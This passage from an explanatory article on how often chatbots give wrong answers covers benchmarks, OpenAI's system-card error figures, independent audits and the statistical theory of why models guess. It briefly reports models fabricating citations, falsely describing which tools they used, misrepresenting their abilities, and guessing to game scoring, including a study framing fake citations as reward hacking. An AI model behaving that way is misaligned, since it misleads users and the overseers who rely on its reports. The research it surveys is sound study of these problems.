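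Google's models changed just as abruptly. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that this model hallucinated at a rate 38 percentage points lower than its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy barely moved, from 56% to 55%, so greater knowledge doesn't explain the drop in errors. Judging by their net scores in March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro gave about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 22.

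These results suggest that developers can make a model guess less without improving its factual knowledge. They also explain why the newest or most capable model does not always guess the least. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' article announcing the test, had already noted that the most accurate models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among those that guessed too readily.

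In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) also found large differences in restraint between models, using a different test design. They wrote 3,000 questions that models should not be able to answer from memory. Some are about invented people or things, events after the model's training, or extremely obscure facts. Others ask for a detail missing from a document supplied with the question. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a model declines or hedges, how often it avoids stating a falsehood without hedging, and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

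The 14 models in the main analysis scored between 0.31 and 0.81. Almost all of them could find an answer when the document did contain it, so poor reading does not explain the low scores. Şenol and colleagues gave credit for hedging, whereas SimpleQA marks a hedged wrong answer as wrong, so a model that hedges could do better on their test than on SimpleQA. They also tested the models without reasoning, so the scores may not apply to the same models at higher reasoning effort.

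### Harder questions than most users ask

The error rates in these tests do not apply to ordinary questions, because the researchers deliberately chose hard ones. A question that models reliably answer correctly, such as the distance from Vienna to Salzburg, would have had little chance of getting into SimpleQA. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a closed-book test that started with questions of interest to many users but kept only those that were difficult for models. Estimating how often chatbots are wrong in everyday use requires samples of real conversations.

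Models scored nearly perfectly on SimpleQA Verified when Haas and colleagues let them use tools, so the results from memory alone are most relevant when a chatbot answers without searching.

AA-Omniscience may underestimate how readily models guess in conversation, because it tells them that declining is better than being wrong, and people seldom do that when they ask a chatbot for a fact.

Few of the questions concern distances or physics. About 15% of SimpleQA's answers are numbers of any kind, 10% are places and nearly a third are dates. Geography is not one of AA-Omniscience's six fields, and physics is only a small part of one. The answers are also short, and Wei and colleagues leave open whether models that give accurate short answers also give accurate long ones.

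A model that guesses the winner of an award will usually be completely wrong, but one that guesses the distance between two cities may be close enough for the user's purpose. On SimpleQA Verified, as in the West Lafayette test, a distance that was 3% off would still normally count as wrong.

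## Error rates of chatbots in everyday use

There are two main ways to measure how often chatbots are wrong in everyday use. A developer can take messages people have sent its chatbot, have a model answer them and count the mistakes. Outsiders cannot see those messages, so they ask the live product their own questions and grade the replies.

OpenAI publishes results of the first kind in its system cards, the reports on testing and safety that accompany its new models. Comparable figures from Anthropic and Google are hard to find. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes tests of recall instead. The model correctly answered 70.2% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified. It answered 12.1% of questions wrong in a deliberately hard 12-language test based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language.

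### How OpenAI counts errors

For the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI chose prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had several models answer them with web search available. A second language model, which could also search the web, acted as the grader. It extracted the factual claims from each answer and looked for errors in them. A chart in the card, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives the results:

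| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

GPT-5's reasoning model had by far the lowest error rates, but at the time ChatGPT answered most questions with the fast model, which got about one claim in ten wrong and made a major error in about one in nine answers.

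OpenAI checked the grader by having people judge claims it had extracted. They agreed with it 75% of the time, and a closer look at the disagreements suggested that the grader had caught more real errors than the people had. The 75% is hard to interpret without knowing which claims the people judged. In an ordinary sample, around nine claims in ten are right, so even a grader that approved everything would agree with careful people about 90% of the time. Either OpenAI's sample contained unusually many doubtful claims, or many of the verdicts were unreliable.

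### From claims to answers

A small error rate per claim becomes a larger one per answer. If each claim has the same probability p of being wrong, and the errors are independent of one another, an answer with n claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 1% per claim, that comes to 5% of answers with five claims, 10% of answers with ten and 39% of answers with fifty.

GPT-5's reasoning model averaged 7.2 correct claims per answer, and 4.5% of its claims were wrong, so it made about 7.5 claims per answer. If errors were independent, about 29% of answers would contain at least one wrong claim (1 − 0.955^7.5). OpenAI's figure of 4.8% is much lower, at least partly because it doesn't count answers with only minor errors.

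The formula also doesn't account for clustering, which puts the same number of wrong claims into fewer answers. A chatbot that takes "Sydney" to mean the one in Nova Scotia will get the distance, the flight time and the time difference wrong in a single answer. The share of answers containing an error would be 4.5% if all answers were the same length and every bad answer were wrong throughout, and 34% if no answer contained more than one error.

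### GPT-5.2 and the effect of search

OpenAI repeated the test for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. According to Aigazine, an AI news site, 0.8% of the reasoning version's claims contained errors, and 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. The site reports rates of 1.5% and 8.8% for GPT-5.1, and 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, with web search, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2's claims were wrong in each of five fields: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law, academic essays, and news. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), OpenAI's launch article, reports that 6.1% of GPT-5.2's answers contained errors, compared with 8.8% of GPT-5.1's. The article describes this as a 30% reduction in answers with errors, whereas the system card describes the model as "on par with (or slightly better) than its predecessors".

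The figures for GPT-5 do not match those in its original card. The error rate per claim is 1.1% instead of 4.5%, but the rate per answer is 7.3% instead of 4.8%. A revised version of the model is unlikely to explain both changes. OpenAI probably altered the prompts, the grader or the way it divides answers into claims. Within the same test, the error rate per claim drops from 1.1% for GPT-5 to 0.8% for GPT-5.2. Comparing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5's original 4.5% would make the improvement look fivefold.

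In the launch article's tests without search, 12.0% of GPT-5.2's answers contained errors, about twice the rate with search. GPT-5.1's rate without search was only slightly higher, at 12.7%, and nearly all of GPT-5.2's improvement appeared with search. OpenAI ran these tests at the highest reasoning effort. Most people use ChatGPT at lower settings, so the error rates they see may well be higher.

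### Conversations that users had flagged

In 2026 OpenAI's system cards covered harder material. The *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published that July, describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI removed details that could identify the users, then measured whether the new model made any factual error and whether it repeated the flagged one. If a user had flagged a wrong distance between two cities, for example, a new answer that corrected the distance but misstated the flight time would count as containing an error but not as repeating the flagged one.

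GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

OpenAI has tested several other releases on flagged conversations. The results for GPT-5.5 come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), and those for GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster model, come from Claimer's *Public evidence library*, which records companies' claims. OpenAI tested updated versions of Sol and the smaller Luna in August, and GPT-6 Astra in September.

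| Model | Compared with | Result on flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | claims "23% more likely" to be correct; answers with an error 3% less common |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | GPT-5.5 | slightly fewer errors |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.5 Instant | error rates about 60% lower |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-5.5 Instant | error rates about 30% lower |
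| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | substantially fewer errors |

The first row probably means that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% less likely to be wrong. If more than 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, a literal 23% increase in that share would take it above 100%. The share of answers with an error barely moved because GPT-5.5 made more claims per answer. For example, using invented figures and assuming errors are independent, a model that makes ten claims per answer and gets 4% of them wrong has an error in 34% of its answers. So does a model that makes thirteen claims per answer and gets 3.1% of them wrong.

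How much better Sol appears depends heavily on the model it is compared with. In July it was only slightly better than GPT-5.5, but in August its error rate was about 60% below that of GPT-5.5 Instant. Between the two results, OpenAI had updated Sol as well as changing the comparison model.

Testing on flagged conversations can also favour a new model unfairly. Suppose two models each make errors in 10% of conversations, but not in the same ones. If the test uses conversations where users flagged the first model's errors, that model would repeat many of them, while the second would go wrong in only about 10% of the conversations. The second would look much better even though the two are equally accurate overall. The cards attribute the flagged errors only to "prior models", so it is hard to tell how large this effect is.

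The August tests also covered two sets of prompts that did not depend on users' complaints. One came from fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, and the other contained difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Sol's error rates were again about 60% below those of GPT-5.5 Instant on both sets. Luna's were over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% lower on the fact-heavy prompts. These results make it unlikely that Sol's improvement on the flagged conversations came only from how OpenAI selected them.

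OpenAI warns that the error rates on all these sets are higher than in normal use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it also tried to forecast behaviour in normal use. It took a uniform sample of past text conversations from users who allow their data to be used to improve its models, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and used another model to look for problems. The GPT-5.6 Sol card describes the rate of fabricated facts as "very low" but adds that the judging model is imprecise in this category. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI suspected that removing personal details had caused false alarms. If an answer refers to a name that is no longer in the conversation, the judging model may flag the name as fabricated.

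### A rate that changed after publication

Outsiders have little chance to check a developer's figures. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of OpenAI's 3 September launch article for GPT-6 Astra. The first copies gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By that evening the figures had dropped to 2% and 9.4%, and by the next day the original figures were back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by "a few percentage points" depending on details of the setup, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates.

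A variation of two points is large when the rate is only 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card contained barely any details of this test, not even the number of items. If there were 500 items, 4.2% would mean 21 failures, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.4% to 6% given chance variation alone. With 5,000 items, the range would be 3.6% to 4.8%.

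Astra's 4.2% rate may not measure errors about the world. OpenAI's launch article, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists this "internal hallucination benchmark" under alignment. It also describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" of misleading claims that a model makes about what it can do, and says that in one evaluation Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its abilities. The ratio of 12.2% to 4.2% is 2.9, so the two benchmarks are probably the same test. A chatbot that promised to send a reminder but had no way to send one would fail it, even if every fact in its answer were right. Astra's 4.2% is therefore not comparable with the 4.5% of false claims that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.

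### Questions put to live products

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, is the first report in an independent series of chatbot tests by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, then marked the answers to 22 questions by hand. These questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, up-to-date information, consistency, and balance on questions that matter to democracy.

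The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive topics. The most common weaknesses were subtler than made-up facts. Some answers presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Others applied a rule from one part of the United Kingdom to the whole country. For example, a chatbot that told all British voters to bring identification would be right about a general election but wrong about an election to the Scottish Parliament. In a few cases a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer altogether.

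Asking a chatbot the same question every day exposes errors that a single test would probably miss. If a chatbot answers a question correctly on nine days out of ten, a researcher who asks once has a 90% chance of seeing no error. Over 70 days, the same chatbot would make seven errors on average. But repeating the questions does not make them more varied. With only 22 questions, each additional failure raises a chatbot's failure rate by 4.5 percentage points, and answers about British public policy are weak evidence of how chatbots handle distances or physics.

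*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a larger audit, limited to news. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess more than 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers. Another 20% had major accuracy problems; ChatGPT, for example, named Francis as the current pope after his death. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

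The 20% is closer than the 45% to the share of answers with false facts, and it resembles OpenAI's own figure for the same period. The broadcasters collected the chatbots' answers in May and June 2025, when GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI found a major error in 20.6% of GPT-4o's answers. The match is partly coincidence, because the broadcasters tested four products and asked only about news. Still, it suggests that OpenAI's method does not produce far lower rates than human markers would. The audit is too old to show how often current models get the news wrong.

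### Why published rates run from under 1% to over 50%

Much of the disagreement between published rates would remain even if everyone tested the same model. The rates for GPT-5's reasoning model in August 2025 cover almost the whole range. The first row comes from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, another chart in the GPT-5 card, and the last follows from the SimpleQA results in that card:

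| Test | Search | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests with long answers | on | wrong claims | 1% or less |
| Typical ChatGPT prompts | on | wrong claims | 4.5% |
| Typical ChatGPT prompts | on | answers with a major error | 4.8% |
| SimpleQA | off | wrong answers, out of all questions | 40% |
| SimpleQA | off | wrong answers, out of questions it didn't get right | about 89% |

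The difficulty of the questions explains part of the spread. The tests with long answers ask for biographies of notable people or details about particular places and broad concepts, much of which a search can find. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, and in this test the model had to answer them from memory. GPT-5.2's results suggest that turning search off roughly doubles the number of answers with errors on typical questions, far too little to explain a rise from 4.8% to 40%.

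The last two rows describe the same answers, in which the model got 55% of the questions right and 40% wrong. The 89% follows Artificial Analysis' definition of the hallucination rate, as does the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Some rates count other kinds of behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card reports that the model was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic. That includes fabricated facts and citations, false reports about which tools the model had used, and answers that sounded more certain than its reasoning. Honest mistakes would not count, so the figure does not estimate how often the model was wrong.

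The grader's accuracy matters most when errors are rare. If a grader marks 0.8% of claims as false, it can have wrongly marked at most 0.8% of all claims, but it may have missed any number of real errors. If it raised no false alarms but caught only half of the real errors, the true rate would be 1.6%. Human markers can miss errors too, as OpenAI found when it compared them with its grader.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in low error rates, and it chooses the prompts, the grader, the settings and the older model for comparison. Its comparisons between models on the same prompts are more trustworthy than its absolute rates, since a flaw in the grader will often affect both models alike. OpenAI also has the great advantage of seeing the questions people really ask. Full Fact and the broadcasters are independent of the AI companies, but they have to invent or select their questions and can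 mark far fewer answers by hand. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, because chatbots use their journalism and compete for their audience. An outside body could avoid most of these problems by grading a random sample of real conversations, but only if the developers supplied them.

None of these studies gives a separate rate for distances or physics. For a question about the distance between two cities, the rate per claim is more useful because the user needs only one number. An explanation of how a wing produces lift contains many claims that build on one another, and one false claim can make the whole explanation wrong.

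## The statistical theory of why models guess

Kalai and colleagues offer a two-part explanation of why a model states a false distance when it could say that it doesn't know. They prove that pretraining leads to errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. They then argue that post-training fails to remove these errors because most tests give credit for a lucky guess and none for admitting ignorance. The proof concerns an idealised model. Most of the criticism is aimed at the argument about tests, which depends on how developers respond to scores.

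### Judging answers and producing them

The proof compares producing a valid answer with judging whether a given answer is valid. Kalai and colleagues show that producing answers is at least as hard as judging them, so a model that often misjudges answers must also often produce wrong ones.

They consider a base model, which is a model after pretraining but before post-training. It gives a probability to every possible answer, so it can also serve as a judge. An answer counts as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible wrong answers, and as an error otherwise. The judge then faces a test in which half the examples are valid answers from the training distribution and half are wrong answers picked at random. The result is

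err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own answers that are wrong, err_judge is the share of the test examples it misjudges, and |V| is the number of valid answers.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and both add to the model's errors. If it accepts a wrong answer, the model gives that answer a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes produce it. If it rejects a valid answer, the model gives too little probability to something people do write. Probabilities must add up to 100%, so the missing share goes to other answers, and most of those are wrong. The factor of two arises because each kind of mistake can occur on only half of the test examples.

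The term |V|/|E| is small when wrong answers far outnumber valid ones. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is about 0.5%. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is at the threshold 1/|E|. It is the difference between how often the model assigns a probability above that threshold to its own output and how often it does so to genuine text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, simply scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

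Suppose a base model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. Leaving aside "I don't know", there is one valid answer and the threshold is 1/364. Every date is just below the threshold, so the judge rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes err_judge 50%. No answer is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 100% − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate would be 364/365, also 99.7%.

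The proof does not depend on next-token prediction or any particular model design. It allows for models that never err, such as one that always replies "I don't know" or one that only copies true sentences from its training text. But these models imitate the language they were trained on poorly, so their δ is large.

### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow no rule or pattern, so a model can't judge a claim about them without having seen the answer. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call these facts arbitrary. One of their examples is what a woman named Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday. They proved that a calibrated base model will make false statements about such facts at a rate close to, or above, the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text.

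The theory counts facts that appear only once because Alan Turing's method uses that count to estimate how much a sample has missed. In a sample of ten statements about where villages are, four might be about village A, three about village B, and one each about C, D and E. Three of the ten statements are about a village that appears only once, so by Turing's method, about 30% of further statements would be about villages that haven't appeared yet. A calibrated model imitates such further text, so about 30% of its statements would also be about villages missing from the sample, and nearly all of those statements would be wrong.

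The model may recall C, D and E well. Facts that appear once are used only to estimate how many others are missing, and the errors are about the missing ones. The 30% is a share of the statements. The share of villages that appear once is 60%, or three of the five.

Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". For arbitrary facts, with 99% probability,

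err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that concern a question answered only once, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then s is 20%, the second term is 0.5% and the third is 1.5%. If the model is calibrated, at least 18% of its responses about birthdays will be wrong, provided that users ask about people as often as the text mentions them. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be 90% and the formula would guarantee nothing.

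Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above s, so for large N the bound could not be much higher.

A larger collection of text does not necessarily lower s. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears just once however much data there is. But they expect most published articles to be mentioned several times, in CVs, indexes and other papers. Their theorem therefore does not explain why models invent references, a well-known problem. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may be too small to store so many titles, which fits the later finding in *Predictable Confabulations* that larger models recall references better.

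Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem experimentally. The predicted relationship held in its general form, with hallucination depending on both the share of facts seen only once and the degree of miscalibration. But the size of each effect varied considerably with the model's type and capacity and with the data, so the formula can't be used to forecast a particular chatbot's error rate. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), the simulations show that changing how much of the training text is novel changes the hallucination rate as the theorem predicts.

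### Small towns and basic physics

The location of a small town is close to an arbitrary fact. Its name may suggest a language and therefore a country, but the coordinates can't be worked out from the name. If a longitude counts as right when it is within a tenth of a degree, there are about 1,800 possible answers worldwide. If the model has the right country, and that country is 5° wide, only 25 remain. With 24 wrong answers instead of about 1,800, the second term of the formula grows from 0.1% to 8%. The theory therefore predicts many errors for places that the training text rarely mentions, even when the model gets the region right, and the GPSBench results match that prediction.

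The distance between two towns is a different kind of fact, because it can be calculated from their positions. The 18,000 places in GPSBench form about 162 million pairs, and most of those distances have probably never appeared in print. A model that calculates them has to learn only 18,000 arbitrary facts, the positions of the places.

Basic physics follows rules. The formula for a falling ball gives the fall time from any height, including heights no textbook mentions. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is "no statistical reason" for models to hallucinate on such systematic facts, and give the example that 572 is less than 120,523. Exceptions in physics include measured values that someone has to look up, such as the energy content of coal coke in the AA-Omniscience test.

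Physics errors must therefore come mostly from other causes, and Kalai and colleagues list several. One is a poor model, either because its design can't represent the right answer or because training hasn't fitted it well. Their example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Whether the sentence is "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same with "He", a trigram model has only the words "out of" to go on. It can't choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind", so it is wrong at least half the time. Counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK was a similar problem for DeepSeek-V3, which received the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. GPT-5.2's trouble with the pendulum in free fall also fits this description, because the model got it right every time once it could reason.

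Another cause of wrong answers is a question unlike those in the training text. Kalai and colleagues mention "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which a model may get wrong because few texts ask it in that form. Stock-answer errors, such as using the centre-of-mass argument for shell fragments that land at different times, probably have the same cause. A third cause is false training text, and the equal-transit-time explanation of lift is a likely example. Kalai and colleagues also mention problems that no computer can solve in a reasonable time, such as breaking a strong cipher, but everyday physics has few of these.

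The theory treats all wrong answers alike, so a longitude that is off by a fifth of a degree counts the same as one on the wrong continent. It also leaves out errors caused by missing context, such as which Sydney the user means.

### Why a guess pays

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way tests are usually scored discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with probability p of being right gains p points on average by answering and none by declining, so guessing raises its expected score, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

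Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. A model that is 60% sure of an answer would fare as follows:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score if it answers | Average score if it declines |
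|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the usual scoring) | 0 | +0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

(The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

School exams have used the same principle. According to *Paper close reading*, a 2026 commentary on the paper, the American SAT deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer until 2016. That penalty corresponds to a threshold of 20%. On average, a student would gain nothing by guessing blindly among five options, but would gain by guessing after ruling one out.

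Kalai and colleagues want the confidence threshold stated in each question's instructions because the right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. A wrong distance can do more harm to a pilot than to a quiz player. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often declines to answer scores best under some penalties, and one that usually answers scores best under others. If the threshold is stated, the same model can score well under all of them by answering only when its confidence is above the threshold.

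They also want the penalties in established tests, such as those for mathematics and programming, and not only in special tests of hallucination. They compare guessing with some chatbots' former habit of beginning replies with "Certainly". Developers can fix that habit with a single test because dropping the word doesn't lower any other score. A developer who reduces guessing, however, may see the model fall in most rankings, because declining to guess lowers its scores on other tests.

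### Whether the theory applies to finished chatbots

The mathematical bound covers base models, but people use models that have also gone through post-training. Post-training can weaken the calibration that the proof relies on, as OpenAI reported for GPT-4. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate because it would answer only with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else.

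But losing calibration may not be enough to prevent errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, replace calibration with a simpler condition, that a model sometimes makes statements that are not in its training text. They call this innovation, and prove that in Kalai and Vempala's setting it almost always leads to hallucination. More training text alone doesn't help as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

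The proof assumes that true statements are rare among all possible ones and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. The second assumption roughly holds for facts such as what someone ate for lunch or where a village is, but not for distances that can be calculated. A model that works out a distance nobody has published makes a new statement and can still be right every time. The proof also defines truth narrowly, counting as fact only what could appear in the source of the training text. A model trained only on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating if it stated something true that Wikipedia doesn't contain.

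*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the argument about scoring altogether. It contends that a transformer, the design behind today's language models, must always generate some continuation and has no internal mechanism for withholding one, so it would have to guess whatever the rewards. But "I don't know" is also a continuation, and models do produce it, as Claude Opus 4 did for most of the questions in SimpleQA Verified. The paper is right that a model can generate text without knowledge, but it doesn't show that training can't change which text the model generates.

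Even with search, a model can still give wrong answers. A model that can look up a town's position no longer has to guess it, and Kalai and Vempala say their theorem justifies consulting a database, even one built only from the training text. But Kalai and colleagues note that the usual scoring still rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing reliable. Search also may not prevent arithmetic mistakes.

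A different impossibility theorem suggests that even rule-following systems need to be able to decline to answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) builds on a proof by Bastounis and colleagues about systems that answer the same question consistently however it is worded. Any such system that always answers must be wrong infinitely often on certain classes of problem, including some in arithmetic. The theorem gives no error rate for ordinary questions, and Ravikumar does not claim that current models are consistent enough for it to apply directly.

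### What abstaining would cost

Penalties help only if a model can identify which of its answers are doubtful. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, suspect that models often can't. They distinguish calibration from discrimination, the ability to assign more confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to pick out the wrong answers.

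In their simulation, a well-calibrated model answers 75% of questions correctly and 25% wrongly. To cut its error rate to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers, or 39 of every 75. The simulated model gives a random right answer more confidence than a random wrong one 71% of the time. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, real models mostly scored 70–85% on this measure for factual questions. At 85%, a model would still have to withhold about 28% of its right answers, and that share would fall below 5% only if the model scored 95% or more.

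They think that developers are unwilling to accept this tradeoff, and that most progress on factual questions has come from models storing more facts rather than getting better at detecting which facts they lack. This is compatible with the change from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave far fewer wrong answers on AA-Omniscience with almost no loss of accuracy. A model can lose few right answers by dropping the guesses it is least sure of, but still lose many if it tries to eliminate the rest.

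Penalty scoring therefore won't produce a model that answers everything it knows and nothing else. If Yona and colleagues are right, a threshold of 90% would make a model safer, but it would answer noticeably fewer questions. They would prefer models to give doubtful answers with suitable caution. Kalai and colleagues also accept that "I don't know" is only one way to express uncertainty, but their scoring scheme gives no credit for the others.

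### Whether scoring causes the guessing

Proving that guessing raises a score under the usual rules is easier than showing that this is why chatbots guess. Ravikumar distinguishes the rewards used to adjust a model's weights during training from the public tests used to rank finished models. A public test changes a model directly only if the developer also trains on it. Otherwise, it influences the model through the developer's choices about what to improve and release.

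Some evidence suggests that training rewards matter. Ravikumar reports that Yin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on school-level maths problems, which involved no tools, made models more likely to call tools that weren't available. Such training rewards only correct numbers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two pairs of models and found that the versions trained for reasoning were 24% worse on average at abstaining when they should. Two pairs are a small sample, and training for reasoning changes much besides the reward for declining to answer.

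Leading models have also come to hallucinate less without any general change in how tests are scored. *Paper close reading* asks why this has happened while their test scores keep rising, if high scores depend on guessing. In its quick check, two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, both declined to give a date when asked for Kalai's birthday. DeepSeek's default model still invented one three times in a row, but declined when the question explicitly offered that option. These are only a few trials of one question, which was well known by then, but they do show that a developer can train a model to decline before the public tests change, and that a small change in wording can be enough to get a model to decline.

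Ravikumar replies that such training reduces the problem mainly when a model recognises its own uncertainty, and conjectures that it may not help when the model wrongly believes it knows the answer. Scoring is also hard to rule out as a cause of the recent improvements, because AA-Omniscience already penalised wrong answers when Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra came out.

The people or programs that grade answers during post-training may encourage guessing in a way that penalties for wrong answers can't correct. If a grader doesn't know the distance between two villages, a precise false figure may look better than an admission of ignorance and earn a higher reward. *Paper close reading* raises this possibility and suggests that the theory may not separate what the model doesn't know from what the grader doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues do acknowledge that a language model used as a grader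 may mark a bluff as correct.

Two papers from late 2026 treat the role of rewards as an open experimental question. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* notes that the theory includes both a lack of knowledge and an incentive to answer but doesn't measure them separately. Its experiment compares obscure but real items with unanswerable ones, so that the model's knowledge stays nearly the same while the honest answer changes. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* calls for trials that randomly assign different rewards during training, then measure false answers, useful answers and needless refusals on the same questions. Some developers have already trained experimental models with rewards for abstaining, but results from small models may not carry over to commercial chatbots.

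### Rankings that penalise wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, on which admitting ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood. In 2026 Ravikumar found the same problem in four tests of general knowledge, common sense, programming and maths. Those four date from 2019 to 2021, so they are better evidence of long-standing practice than of the newest rankings.

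Some specialised rankings of factual reliability penalise wrong answers. AA-Omniscience deducts one point for each, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. The FACTS leaderboard, which also tests factual reliability, reports both accuracy and how often models hedge, according to Ravikumar. But no established general test of maths, programming or reasoning appears to have adopted the stated thresholds that Kalai and colleagues proposed.

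Adding penalties can change a ranking considerably. Ravikumar rescored the published SimpleQA results of eight models from 2024:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
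| A model that never answers | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o was second in accuracy but sixth with a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer. With a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet was the best of the eight models, having declined to answer three-quarters of the questions. A model that never answers would have beaten them all under either penalty, because every model was wrong on more than half of the questions it attempted. Ravikumar therefore recommends publishing scores for a range of penalties and how often each model declined. The original proposal requires telling models about the penalty in the instructions, and the rescoring can't show how they would have behaved if they had been told.

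## What models can tell about their own uncertainty, and what readers hear

Researchers have tried to identify a model's doubtful answers from the probability it gives each answer, how well its answers agree when the question is repeated, and the confidence it states when asked. Each gives some indication of whether the answer is right, but someone who asks a chatbot how far apart two towns are normally sees none of them.

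### The probability of the answer

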